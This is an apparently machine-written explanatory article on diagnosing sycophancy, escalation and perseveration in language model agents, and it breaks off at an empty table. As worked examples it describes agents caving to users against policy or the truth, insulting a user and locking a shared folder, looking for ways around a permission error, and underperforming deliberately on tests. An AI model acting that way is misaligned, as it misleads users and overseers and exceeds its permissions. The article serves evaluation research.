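# Sycophancy and escalation in language model agents: how to tell propensity from capability failures

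## What pressure does to agents, and why the cause matters

A language model agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools, memory or messages. Companies use these agents for software, research and customer support. Users sometimes insult an agent, flatter it, contradict it, or leave it running while the same step fails repeatedly. Some agents respond by escalating, which means using stronger words or actions than the situation warrants. Others become sycophantic, which means they agree with, praise or endorse a user beyond what the evidence or the user's own interest supports. Others get stuck. Anyone who reads the log can see which of these happened, but finding out why takes more work, and a fix aimed at the wrong cause will usually not change the behaviour.

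### What the model receives at each step

A model on its own turns a context (the text, and sometimes images, that it receives) into an output. The harness, which engineers also call a scaffold, is the software around the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as the software that controls what the model receives, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its state and when a run may stop.

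*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions for the model, a list of available tools, a description of which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user's files, the current directory, and finally the user's message. Each item has a role that sets its weight, with the system and the developer above the user. The model then returns either a final message or a request for a tool, such as a command to run. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the request and the result to the prompt, and sends everything back to the model. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message without requesting another tool.

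Text accumulates in the model's input, so an insult in the second message is still there at the fortieth step, along with every failed command. But a model can take in only so much text at once, so when the total passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which is called compaction. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a similar coding agent, warns that compaction can remove detailed instructions from early in a conversation. It also notes that the harness adds its own text, so an agent may follow a rule that its user never wrote.

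Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and its harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its definitions. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the harness's work into six jobs: it turns raw feedback into observations, selects the context, controls retries and stopping, carries out actions, updates memory, and enforces permissions and budgets. Context and memory matter most for an agent under pressure, because they determine how much of the pressure and how much of the rules reach the model.

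### Where the agreeable manner comes from

Much of how an agent responds to people comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on human preferences. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The fit usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores, while keeping it close to the model they started with.

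In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive how training changes a model's tendency to agree with users. In the idealised case, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r(y)}$ and rescales, where $r(y)$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers. When a user states something false, and answers that agree score higher on average than answers that correct the error, even a small $\beta$ makes agreement more common. The size of the increase also depends on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting model's probability of agreeing. This product is largest when $p$ is one half and close to zero when the model almost always or almost never agrees, so training can increase agreement more when the model is unsure about the subject.

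How much human raters reward agreement is less settled. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 specialists, and 88.7% agreed that preference training is the primary cause of this kind of behaviour. The preference data give that view only modest support. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how far the answers in three large preference datasets sided with the user. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often, but by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often widest where the user was right. The results also differed between datasets. When users made invalid moral claims, voters on the open platform Chatbot Arena favoured the agreeable answer by 23.4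 points, while annotators from five countries in the Community Alignment dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Preference training can amplify a taste for agreement, but whether it does so in a given model depends on who rated the answers and what the questions were about.

### Three pressures and the behaviour each tends to produce

Provocation is hostility towards the agent, or an attempt to make it feel guilty or rejected. It can lead the agent to escalate. For example, a user writes, "You useless machine, you've ruined my report," and the agent replies that the user is plainly incompetent and locks the shared folder. An obstacle can also trigger escalation, as when an agent gets a permission error and looks for a way around the restriction.

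Flattery is praise or warmth towards the agent that makes disagreement awkward. It tends to produce sycophantic drift, which is sycophancy that grows over the turns of a conversation or the steps of a task. For example, an agent begins by asking a user about costs. The user writes, "You're the only one who really understands my business plan." Ten messages later, the agent calls the plan a sure thing.

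Under repetition, an agent keeps receiving the same message or result, with no new information. It typically responds with perseveration, which means continuing or repeating an action or reply after evidence that it does not work. For example, a tool returns "file not found" for the fourth time and the agent sends the identical command again.

These pairings are only tendencies, and one kind of pressure can produce the response usually paired with another. The tactics that Bhattacharjee and colleagues use to draw out unwarranted agreement include hostility and persistence as well as flattery. An agent facing abuse may therefore give in rather than become hostile in return.

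### One refund, three explanations

Suppose a shop gives refunds within 14 days of purchase. On day 35 a customer writes in capitals, demands a full refund and threatens to post bad reviews. The agent apologises, asks for the order number, receives several more furious messages while it looks up the order, and then issues the refund. This exchange is invented, but *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for handling upset people, includes a customer with the same dates, demand and threat.

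The tester should first check that the refund was wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out errors in the evaluator and the test environment before blaming an agent. For example, a tester with an outdated copy of the shop's policy would count a correct refund as a failure. If the policy does say 14 days, the transcript still has three possible explanations.

The mistaken refund may be a capability failure, meaning that the agent cannot do the right thing in that situation even when well prompted and given time. For example, the model may be unable to work out reliably from two dates that the refund window has closed. A polite customer with the same order would then get the money too, so the shouting is not the cause. Shapira and colleagues make a similar distinction when they exclude "competency failures", errors that arise even when the user has expressed no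 view, from their measure of sycophancy. The fix is a more capable model or a tool that calculates the deadline, since an instruction to stand firm against angry customers would not improve the agent's date arithmetic.

The failure may instead be one of propensity: the agent can do the right thing, as a control condition shows, but tends to do something else. In this case, the agent correctly refuses the polite customer every time and pays only the furious one. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally describe the contrast as what a system can do against what it tends to do. In an earlier paper, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, some of the same researchers (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) give the example of a system that can assign staff to tasks well but does it badly because it favours a certain gender or age. A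 better calculator would not fix a propensity failure. The developer has to change the tendency, through training or instructions, or take the decision away from the agent.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also show why changing a tendency requires care. The usual model of capability gives the chance of success as $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task and $a$ the sharpness of the threshold, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, $\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$, and add a normalising factor. Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only while it lies between $b_l$ and $b_u$. For example, a support agent trained hard to resist angry customers may turn away one whose parcel did arrive broken.

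The remaining possibility is a harness failure, in which the way the harness presents the situation causes the wrong behaviour, and changing the presentation fixes it. For example, the refund policy may have been at the top of the conversation and been lost when the harness compacted the history. Stored memories can also cause the failure. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks that build up in agents' memories, describes customer-service agents that extend an old refund to cases the policy excludes, or that start treating aggressive public complaints as a normal way around the proper procedure. If the harness gives the model such a memory, the refund looks like established practice. The engineer should then keep the policy in text that survives compaction, or clean up the memory. Retraining the model would be expensive and would not fix the cause.

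Different causes can produce the same behavior. Angry customers write a lot, and long conversations trigger compaction. If the harness loses the policy during compaction, the agent will refuse short polite requests and grant long angry ones, just as it would if the model yielded to anger. To separate the two causes, a neutral baseline (the same task without the provocation, flattery or repetition under test) must match the original in length. Some failures also depend on the combination of model and interface, since, as Zhang and colleagues observe, an interface that one model handles easily can be hard for another. In such cases, either a new model or a new interface might fix the problem, and it is reasonable to choose between them on cost.

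A single transcript is also weak evidence about the cause, because model outputs vary from run to run. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method for tracing failed runs to flaws in the harness. The method merges the diagnoses of many runs before changing anything, since a single failure can be an accident. Separating the three causes requires controlled comparisons over repeated runs.

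### Sycophancy towards a position and towards a person

"Sycophancy" covers several behaviours, and a tester has to know which one they are testing for. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy from 2023 to 2026 and classified the behaviours studied by whether the model responds to the user's position (a claim, an opinion, a value) or to the user as a person (abilities, character, feelings), and by whether it does so openly or subtly. Each number in the table is a count of papers, and one paper can fall into several cells.

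| What the model responds to | Openly | Subtly |
|---|---|---|
| Position: a claim that one can check | Contradicts a correct answer in favour of the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) |
| Position: an opinion or value | Adopts or endorses the user's view (30) | Favours the user's view by framing, hedging or omission (16) |
| Person: traits | Praises the user's ability, character or work (12) | Defers or lowers its standards without saying so (1) |
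| Person: emotions | Endorses the user's feelings, whether or not they are warranted (11) | Puts comfort first and leaves out unwelcome feedback (5) |

The refund agent's behaviour could fit more than one row. If it accepts the customer's claim that the refund window is still open, it is yielding to a position. If it tells the customer that their fury is entirely reasonable, it is responding to a person, and it could do that while correctly refusing the refund. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which concerns whether a model adopts a position, from praise, which concerns how favourably it judges the position, the work or their author.

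Sycophancy toward a user's position and sycophancy toward the user as a person need different tests. For a position, testers often have a correct answer to check the model against. In one common method, belief injection, the user states a view before or alongside the question, and the tester compares the model's answer with the one it gives when the user states no view. In a rebuttal test, the model answers first, the user objects without offering new evidence, and the tester counts how often the model abandons its answer. Neither method works well for praise or comfort, because there is seldom a right amount to compare with. Testers instead submit the same piece of writing twice, once as something the user likes and once as something the user dislikes, and measure how much warmer the feedback is when the user likes it. Or they give the model a request for advice and compare its reply with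 a crowd's replies to the same request.

The label "sycophancy" is also less settled for flattery and emotional endorsement than for yielding to a position. Ye and colleagues asked specialists to rate behaviours from −3 to +3, with higher scores for more sycophantic ones. Yielding to a position scored about the same whether the model did it openly (1.13) or subtly (1.20). Open flattery and emotional endorsement averaged 1.15, but the subtle forms averaged only 0.14, close to neutral. A tester who wants to count softened criticism as sycophancy should expect disagreement and state in advance what the user loses by it.

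Scores from one kind of test do not carry over to the other. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which uses factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing in open-ended advice. Ye and colleagues attribute the reversal to the two benchmarks measuring different behaviours.

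## How to tell inability from propensity

The comparisons that separate the three causes are easiest to run in a fixed order. The evaluator first runs the neutral baseline several times and sorts the test items by whether the model solves them reliably. The evaluator then adds the pressure while changing nothing else, raises the reasoning effort or improves the prompt, changes how the harness presents the situation, and finally compares the results.

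### What the agent does without pressure

One neutral run is too few to show whether an agent can do a task. Besides random variation, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording and a fault in reading the answer as reasons why a single item may fail. A single success is no more informative, because even an agent that succeeds in all of $n$ runs could still have a true failure rate as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, at 95% confidence. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, drew 21 answers to each moral question and note that 21 identical answers still allow a 13% chance of the opposite one. By the same formula, five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 45%, and fifty with a rate of 6%. Each run of an agent should also start from the same files, accounts and memory, so that changes made in one run don't affect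 the next.

The tester then sorts the items by whether the model can solve them. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models under 13 kinds of pressure. It counted a reasoning item as solvable for a model that answered correctly in at least 80% of neutral attempts, and as unsolvable at 20% or below. Every conversation opened with the plain question, so each model gave 13 neutral answers per item. To classify the item for one conversation, the researchers used only the answers from the other 12. Otherwise, a lucky first answer could help place an item in the solvable group and also be the answer they then tested under pressure.

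This sorting separates two behaviours that look identical in a log. In a flip, the model gives up an answer it reliably reaches without pushback, while in deference it adopts a user's answer to a problem it cannot reliably solve. Most of the concessions Yang and colleagues saw on hard puzzles were deference.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for saying that a model knows an answer. It requires 80% of 50 sampled answers to be correct, and the model must give the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely one. The second condition can only be checked with access to the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial providers do not offer.

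Items between the two thresholds are worth keeping and reporting as a separate group, because pressure has its largest effect on them. Huang and Zhang found that when a user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion, models changed their verdicts about 40 percentage points more often on questions where their neutral answers were divided than on questions where those answers all agreed. An agent facing one ambiguous decision is in the same position as a model whose neutral answers are divided.

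### Adding the pressure and nothing else

The cleanest control replays the same conversation and deletes only the line that applies the pressure. Huang and Zhang do this with a question, an answer the model has already given, one line from the user, and a request to answer again. They measure the effect of a line as

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(r_i^{\text{pressure}} - r_i^{\text{control}}\right),$$

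where $r_i$ is the share of replays of item $i$ in which the answer changes, and $N$ is the number of items. Subtracting the control matters because models sometimes change their answer when a user merely asks again. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this rate reached 26% on the longer arithmetic problems. A raw count would have put all of those changes down to the user's pushback.

Deleting one sentence barely changes the length of a conversation, but a provocation of forty messages also needs the length-matched baseline described earlier.

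Even the form of the final question can distort the result. Huang and Zhang asked some questions as "was the action wrong?" and others as "was the action acceptable?", so "no" meant opposite verdicts. Pressure often made models more likely to say "no" to both. A tester who used only the first wording would count part of that shift as a change of mind. Using both wordings or letting the agent answer freely reduces the problem. If the agent takes actions, the tester can score what it did, such as whether it issued the refund.

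Yang and colleagues exclude conversations in which the model already agreed with the user before the pressure began, since it could not then give in. Changes towards the truth also need to be counted separately from changes away from it, because a changed answer can be an improvement. In arithmetic, Huang and Zhang found that one model responded to challenges by recalculating and mostly corrected its errors, while another abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

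In *CausalT5k* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 96.7% of 304 items before pressure and 27.3% afterwards. Without the neutral half of the pair, a tester would see only the second figure and could wrongly conclude that the model was bad at causal reasoning.

### Giving the model more help

If an agent fails a task, the tester should check whether it can succeed with more reasoning. Yang and colleagues reran two of their models at maximum reasoning effort, which lets a model write out long working before it answers. Before any pressure, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 24.4% of the hardest logic puzzles with reasoning off and 98.1% with reasoning at maximum. On systems of linear equations, its score rose from 0.0% to 99.4%. A tester who ran the model only with reasoning off would have concluded that it couldn't solve the equations.

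Extra reasoning can change a model's tendencies as well as its success rate. Claude-Sonnet-5 endorsed users' personal choices, which have no correct answer to work out, in 44.2% of conversations with reasoning off and 25.2% with reasoning at maximum. GPT-5.6-Luna barely changed. So if an agent stops giving in to users once it reasons for longer, the tester still has to check whether it can solve the neutral version of the task at both settings. If it already could with reasoning off, lack of ability is an unlikely explanation for its giving in. Replies that exceed the output limit also need care; the researchers treated Claude-Sonnet-5's as missing instead of scoring them as failures.

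A prompt can improve an agent's decisions by supplying a method or by correcting a tendency. For the refund agent from the previous section, "count the days since purchase before you decide" supplies a method, while "give angry customers the same decision as polite ones" addresses only the tendency to treat them differently. If the second instruction alone restores the correct refusal, the agent could already do the date arithmetic.

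Models show some abilities only on request. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), three models gave no supernatural or other non-causal solutions by default, but produced them in 80–87% of trials when the prompt asked for them. These trials were exploratory and there were only 90, so they show that the models had the ability but provide little evidence of how common such gaps between ability and default behavior are.

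### Changing the presentation

In the harness test, the tester holds the model, task and pressure constant and changes how the same information reaches the model. The tester might repeat the refund policy beside the latest message, remove a misleading memory, or show the full text of an error that the harness had shortened.

Changing the harness is a fair test only if the information given to the model stays the same. A harness that calculates the refund deadline would also stop the mistaken refunds, but by supplying an ability the model lacked. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) uses harness changes this way, classifying failures by the capability that fell short, such as choosing the right tool or finding a fact in a long history, and matching each to a change that could make up for it. Improvement after a harness change is therefore weak evidence of a harness failure when the change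 gave the model extra help.

The evidence on how much harnesses matter is mixed. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) ran six models in three widely used agent frameworks, and each model's scores varied by at most 2–3 points across frameworks. This is a reason not to blame the harness by default, but a weaker reason to skip testing it, because switching between general-purpose frameworks may not change where the policy is placed or what memory contains.

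Total scores can also hide the effect of a harness change. *ProbeAgent* (2026) grouped 961 agent failures by specific error, such as transferring a customer to a human and then skipping the required closing actions. Some of these errors persisted when the model or the harness changed. A broad category for incomplete work held 264 failures from 163 different groups. If a new harness fixed one of those errors and introduced another, the category's total would not change. The tester should write down the exact error before changing anything, and then count that error.

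### What each pattern implies

| Neutral runs | Same task under pressure | What restores the right behaviour | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong | Wrong about as often | Nothing the tester tried | Capability failure, for the prompts and effort tested |
| Mostly wrong | Wrong about as often | More reasoning, or a prompt that supplies a method | The usual settings leave an ability unused |
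| Mostly wrong | Wrong in the way the user suggests | More reasoning, which also fixes the neutral runs | Deference: no reliable answer, and a tendency to take the user's |
| Mostly right | Mostly wrong | Nothing, or an instruction about how to treat the user | Propensity failure |
| Mostly right | Mostly wrong, but right with neutral text of the same length | The same information in a different place or form | Mixed: a tendency that the presentation makes worse |
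| Mostly right | Mostly wrong, and equally wrong with neutral text of the same length | The same information in a different place or form | Harness failure, perhaps with a weakness on long inputs |
| Divided | Mostly wrong | More reasoning and an instruction each help in part | Mixed: shaky ability and a tendency to yield |
| Mostly right | Holds firm, but also rejects valid corrections | An instruction to check the user's evidence | Propensity failure in the opposite direction |

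When a failure may have more than one cause, comparing refusal rates across conditions can help separate them. Suppose the refund agent correctly refuses 80% of polite customers and 40% of furious ones. The engineer moves the policy next to the latest message, and the rates rise to 90% and 65%. The gap between polite and furious customers has shrunk from 40 points to 25, so part of the effect of fury depended on the harness. The remaining 25 points are the best candidate for a tendency in the model, and the 10% of polite customers who still get a wrongful refund need another explanation. The report should include all four rates, because this reading depends on comparing them.

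Assigning each failure to a single cause can hide overlap between causes. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) classifies 2,100 failed runs, some of which fit two of its definitions. The share of the 2,100 runs counted as capability failures is either 17.3% or 24.3%, depending on which definition is applied first.

### Tendencies that can fail in two directions

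The last row of the table has no counterpart for capabilities. In the capability model introduced earlier, $P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$, more ability never hurts. The two-sided model of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, for a tendency of strength $\theta$ and a band from $b_l$ to $b_u$, reads in full:

$$P = \frac{\sigma(a'(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a'(b_u - \theta))}{\sigma(a' r)^2}, \qquad r = \frac{b_u - b_l}{2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1.$$

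The denominator makes success certain at the middle of the band, however narrow the band is. The adjusted slope $a'$ makes the edges steeper for narrow bands and keeps the probability at each edge close to one half. Without these corrections, an agent at the middle of a band from −1 to 1, with slope 1, would succeed only 53% of the time.

With them, the half-width $r$ is 1 and $a'$ is $e$, about 2.72. At $\theta = 1$ the numerator is $\sigma(5.44) \times \sigma(0) \approx 0.498$ and the denominator is $\sigma(2.72)^2 \approx 0.880$, which gives 0.57. At $\theta = 2$ the second factor in the numerator falls to $\sigma(-2.72) \approx 0.062$, and success drops to 0.07.

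| $\theta$ | Capability model with $b = -1$, $a = 1$ | Two-sided model with band −1 to 1, $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

Success can depend on agreeableness in this way. A customer might correctly point out that the agent misread the order date but wrongly insist that the shop allows refunds for 30 days. An agent with an agreeableness of 2 concedes both points, one at −2 rejects both, and only one near the middle corrects the date and keeps to the policy. Training that moves the first agent from 2 to −2 would stop it from giving in but leave its success on this item at 7%.

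Some items need a balanced agent, while on others the tendency makes no difference. Asking for the shop's opening hours, for example, does not test agreeableness, so that item's band has no limits. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues record both ends of each band because a band from −1 to 1 and a band without limits can have the same midpoint.

Agreeableness may not be a single scale. If it were, a model that readily gives up right answers should also readily give up wrong ones. In *CausalT5k*, Claude Haiku 3.5 abandoned 75.8% of its right answers under pressure but corrected only 5.4% of its wrong ones. GPT-5.2 abandoned 12.7% and corrected 64.9%. Ability probably explains part of this difference, since a model has to find the right answer to switch to it.

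Experiments on models' internal activity also suggest that caving to false claims and accepting valid corrections are partly separate tendencies. Vennemeyer and colleagues altered this activity in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to make them agree more with false claims. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, this changed the rate of agreement with false claims by an average of 16.6 points across the model's layers. Of the other two behaviours, agreement with true claims and praise, the more affected changed by only 1.0 point. A tester should report the rates of caving and accepting valid corrections side by side, because a single agreeableness score could look moderate for an agent that often caves and often rejects valid corrections.

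### What measurements of propensity have shown

To test their model, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote 1,412 multiple-choice items on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on things one knows nothing about). They kept the items easy so that models would rarely fail for lack of ability. GPT-4.1 estimated the band for each item from a written rubric. The researchers gave twelve models (ten open-weight models from six families, plus GPT-4o and o1) instructions that ranged from extreme bias in one direction to extreme bias in the other. They then calculated the value of $\theta$ that made each model's right and wrong choices most probable.

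For most combinations of model and propensity, the estimate followed the instruction, with a correlation of 0.9 or more. But some models did not respond as instructed. Llama 3.2 stayed on the cautious side of the ultracrepidarianism scale even when told to be overconfident, and the researchers could not tell whether it was unable to follow the instruction or resisted it. The method for measuring propensity can therefore fail to separate inability from propensity, as it is meant to do.

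In a more demanding test, the researchers used six existing benchmarks that were not designed around a propensity. They trained a program on five of them to predict which questions a model would get right, then tested it on the sixth. Adding the propensity demands of each question to its capability demands improved the AUROC by 0.019 on average. (AUROC measures how well a predictor ranks successes above failures; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The gain was small but statistically significant, and it appeared for ten of twelve models. The gain was not significant when the program was trained and tested on questions from the same benchmarks. These results support the two-sided model as a way to describe behaviour, but they do not show that it can predict what an agent will do with an angry customer, since the four propensities did not include sycophancy and none of the tests involved a long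 task.

The battery that Romero and colleagues released in October 2026 covers more of the relevant propensities. It tests 28, including agreeableness, conformity and cooperativeness, with 8,376 items on a scale from −3 to +3. In one cooperativeness example, a partner department asks the agent to co-sign its failed audit. Signing would trigger an investigation, and the agent's own department would lose its budget. The rubric sets the upper end of the band at +2, because only a very strong urge to cooperate would lead an agent to sign. Each generated item tests one side of a scale, so a tester needs items from both sides to find out whether an agent is too agreeable or too stubborn.

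Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to estimate any system's propensities, and they leave agents and long conversations to later work. They did check whether a second language model, shown only the rubric and the item, could recover the band the item's generator intended. It matched both ends exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level on both ends for 83.2%. An estimate from a handful of items could therefore easily be off by one level, and the conformity set has only 48 items.

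### Where the distinction is hard to draw

Good judgement may itself be an ability, and Romero and colleagues accept that some traits proposed as propensities may turn out to be capabilities. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, sorts more than 3,600 failed runs into what it calls capability dimensions, including cases where an agent submits its output despite explicit evidence that it is wrong. If the agent can recognise the error, that is a propensity failure by the definitions used here. But some models may lack the skill of noticing that a user's insistence has replaced evidence. A tester can check by showing the model another agent's conversation with the same furious customer and asking whether the refund was correct. A model that finds the mistake there but makes it in its own conversation has the judgement and is not using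 it.

No number of failures proves that a model is unable to do something, because the tester may have used the wrong prompt or the model may have underperformed deliberately. A single success shows that the model can do it, at least sometimes. Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model does on a test and what it could do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim which omits the prompts, tools and settings is a claim about one test configuration. It cites the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, which observed that models often succeed with better prompts and tools after failing without them. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer's capability result is a lower bound, since someone with a better harness or more computing power may get more out of the same model.

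How much a hidden ability matters depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone assessing whether a model could be dangerous has to consider abilities that only an expert could draw out. A shop that runs a refund agent mostly needs to know whether the model can do the task at an acceptable price and speed. For that purpose, the tester can fix a reasonable amount of help in advance, such as three prompts, two effort settings and 20 runs of each, and call what still fails a capability failure under those conditions. A better prompt can still overturn that verdict.

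Evidence from inside a model does not settle whether a failure comes from inability or propensity. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which kinds of capability a user's request called for. The probes found information that the models did not put into words, though a different prompt might lead the models to state it. The experiments did not test whether the models use this information when they choose a tool, and the models may be unable to use it.

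A model may also have an ability but lose it when a task demands too much at once. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 agent runs and found that some models under heavy load produced malformed tool calls or repeated text in loops. Such a model can make correct tool calls in a simple test, and nothing suggests that it prefers malformed ones. The capability model fits this case well if load counts as extra difficulty, a higher $b$. Long angry messages can add load in the same way, which is another reason to run the length-matched control.

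These difficulties make a case for treating inability and propensity as two ends of a continuum. What a model "cannot" do changes with reasoning effort, as the linear equations showed, and pressure moves models most where their own answers are divided. The mathematics also lends some support, since the formula for the two-sided model becomes the capability model as the upper end of the band goes to infinity.

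A continuum between inability and propensity describes the data better than two separate categories, so a tester should record success rates and not just a verdict. The distinction is still useful because the engineer has to choose what to change. An agent that refuses 98% of polite customers and 30% of furious ones clearly has a propensity problem, while one that refuses 30% of both clearly has an inability problem. An agent that refuses 60% of polite customers and 30% of furious ones has both, so it makes sense to try each fix separately and measure both groups again.

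## Pushback: when an agent gives up a correct answer

Pushback here means disagreement from a user who offers no new evidence. An agent that gives in to it can do more harm than a chat model, because its next step may be to delete or rewrite correct work. Most controlled experiments on pushback use chat models without tools, but a few recent ones examine what an agent does after it gives in.

### Which wrong answers models adopt

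Yang and colleagues wrote 200 questions, 50 each on common facts, reasoning, open questions and mental health. In each conversation, the user first asked the question without suggesting an answer, then pushed one answer over three more turns, starting with "Hmm, I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X." If the question had a correct answer, X was wrong. The push came in 13 versions: one with nothing added, eight that opened with a fallacy (such as a claim of expertise), and four that opened with a statement of emotion. They tested eight models on every combination of question and version with reasoning turned off, and retested two of them at maximum reasoning.

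Two other models graded the replies. On a sample of 120 replies where the two graders agreed, the majority of three human annotators gave the same label in 118 cases. The researchers counted an adoption when a model's last reply endorsed the pushed answer and its first reply had not. These are the rates with reasoning off:

| Type of question | Example | What the user pushes | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
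| Facts, common and clinical | The capital of France | Lyon | 1.3% |
| Puzzle, easy to check | The colour of the Swede's house, which a clue states | A different colour | 6.4% |
| Linear equations | Four to eight unknowns | A slightly altered solution | 6.4% |
| Puzzle, hard to check | The Dane's pet, which takes several clues to work out | The wrong pet | 29.7% |
| Unknowable quantity | The exact number of stars in a small galaxy | "Exactly 49 billion" | 8.0% |
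| Contested policy | Abortion law | One side's position | 13.1% |
| Personal choice | A warm bath or a slow walk tonight | The bath | 77.0% |

The type of question mattered much more than the language model or the form of pressure. Removing question type from a statistical model of the results lowered McFadden's $R^2$, a measure of fit, by 0.485. Removing the language model's identity lowered it by 0.139, and removing the form of pressure lowered it by 0.009. However, the researchers chose how varied the questions were, so question type would explain less of the results in a test with only factual questions.

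Neither a bath nor a walk is a wrong choice, so a model that supports the user's preference has not given up a correct answer, and the 77.0% for personal choices is not an error rate. Such agreement can still do harm when more is at stake, but it belongs in the same category as flattery and emotional support.

### The cost of checking a claim

Yang and colleagues explain the gap between facts and hard puzzles by verification cost, meaning how much work it takes to check the user's claim. For a logic puzzle, they define it as the smallest number of clues that together rule the claim out:

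$$\min\nolimits_k(a) = \min\{\,|S| : S \subseteq C,\ S \cup \{a\}\ \text{is unsatisfiable}\,\}$$

Here $C$ is the puzzle's list of clues, $a$ is the user's claim and $S$ is any selection of clues. "Unsatisfiable" means that no solution fits both the claim and all the clues in $S$. If one clue gives the Swede's colour as white, the claim that it is red contradicts that clue alone, so the cost is 1. In the same puzzle, the claim that the Dane owns the dog is compatible with any three clues, and ruling it out takes four, so the cost is 4. The researchers computed these values with constraint-solving programs.

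Each of the twelve puzzles appeared with two questions, one shallow and one deep, and the same list of clues. One clue was enough to refute the wrong answer pushed on the model for the shallow question, while the deep question took 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues. All eight models adopted the wrong answer more often on the deep question, by 7.3 to 43.1 percentage points. Adoption reached 48.0% when the model had to combine 12 or 16 clues.

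Deep questions are harder both to solve and to check, so the puzzles alone cannot show which difficulty matters. The linear equations help separate the two, because solving eight equations takes a long calculation, but anyone can refute a wrong solution by substituting it into one equation. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna solved none of the systems, yet only 1.2% of its conversations about them ended with the user's answer. Being able to check a claim easily seems to protect a model that cannot find the answer itself. The protection was incomplete, since the model endorsed the user's solution at some point in 27.6% of those conversations.

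### Flips, deference and the puzzles in between

A model can have a low adoption rate because it keeps its correct answers under pushback or because it can solve most of the puzzles. To separate these explanations, Yang and colleagues sorted the puzzles by each model's neutral answers, using the diagnostic procedure above. On deep puzzles, models gave up an answer they could reliably reach in 11 of 310 conversations, a flip rate of 3.5%. When they could not reliably solve the puzzle, they adopted the user's answer in 114 of 321 conversations, a deference rate of 35.5%. Claude-Sonnet-5 flipped in 1 of 80 conversations and deferred in 13 of 24.

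A model's correct first answer may be a lucky guess. In 70 conversations, a model gave the right answer to a deep puzzle that it usually got wrong. It then adopted the user's answer in 27 of them (38.6%), about as often as when it had been wrong from the start (34.7%). There were only 9 conversations in which a model abandoned a correct first answer to a puzzle it could reliably solve. A tester who counted every abandoned correct answer as a flip would have counted 36, but three quarters of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses.

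Many deep puzzles fell into neither group, because the model solved them only some of the time. The per-model figures add up to 309 adoptions on deep puzzles, of which flips and deference account for 125. The other 184 came from 411 conversations about the puzzles the model solved only sometimes, a rate of about 45%. So deference makes up most of the adoptions that fit either label, but less than half of all adoptions on deep puzzles. The high rate on sometimes-solved puzzles fits Huang and Zhang's finding that pressure has the most effect where a model's neutral answers are divided.

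### Why a single score can misrank models

Suppose a model reliably solves a share $p$ of the questions and cannot solve the rest. With flip rate $f$ and deference rate $d$, its overall adoption rate is

$$pf + (1-p)d.$$

Models A and B below have the flip and deference rates that Yang and colleagues measured on deep puzzles. They differ only in how many questions they can solve. Model C is more capable but flips twice as often.

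| Model | Questions solved | Flip rate | Deference rate | Overall adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
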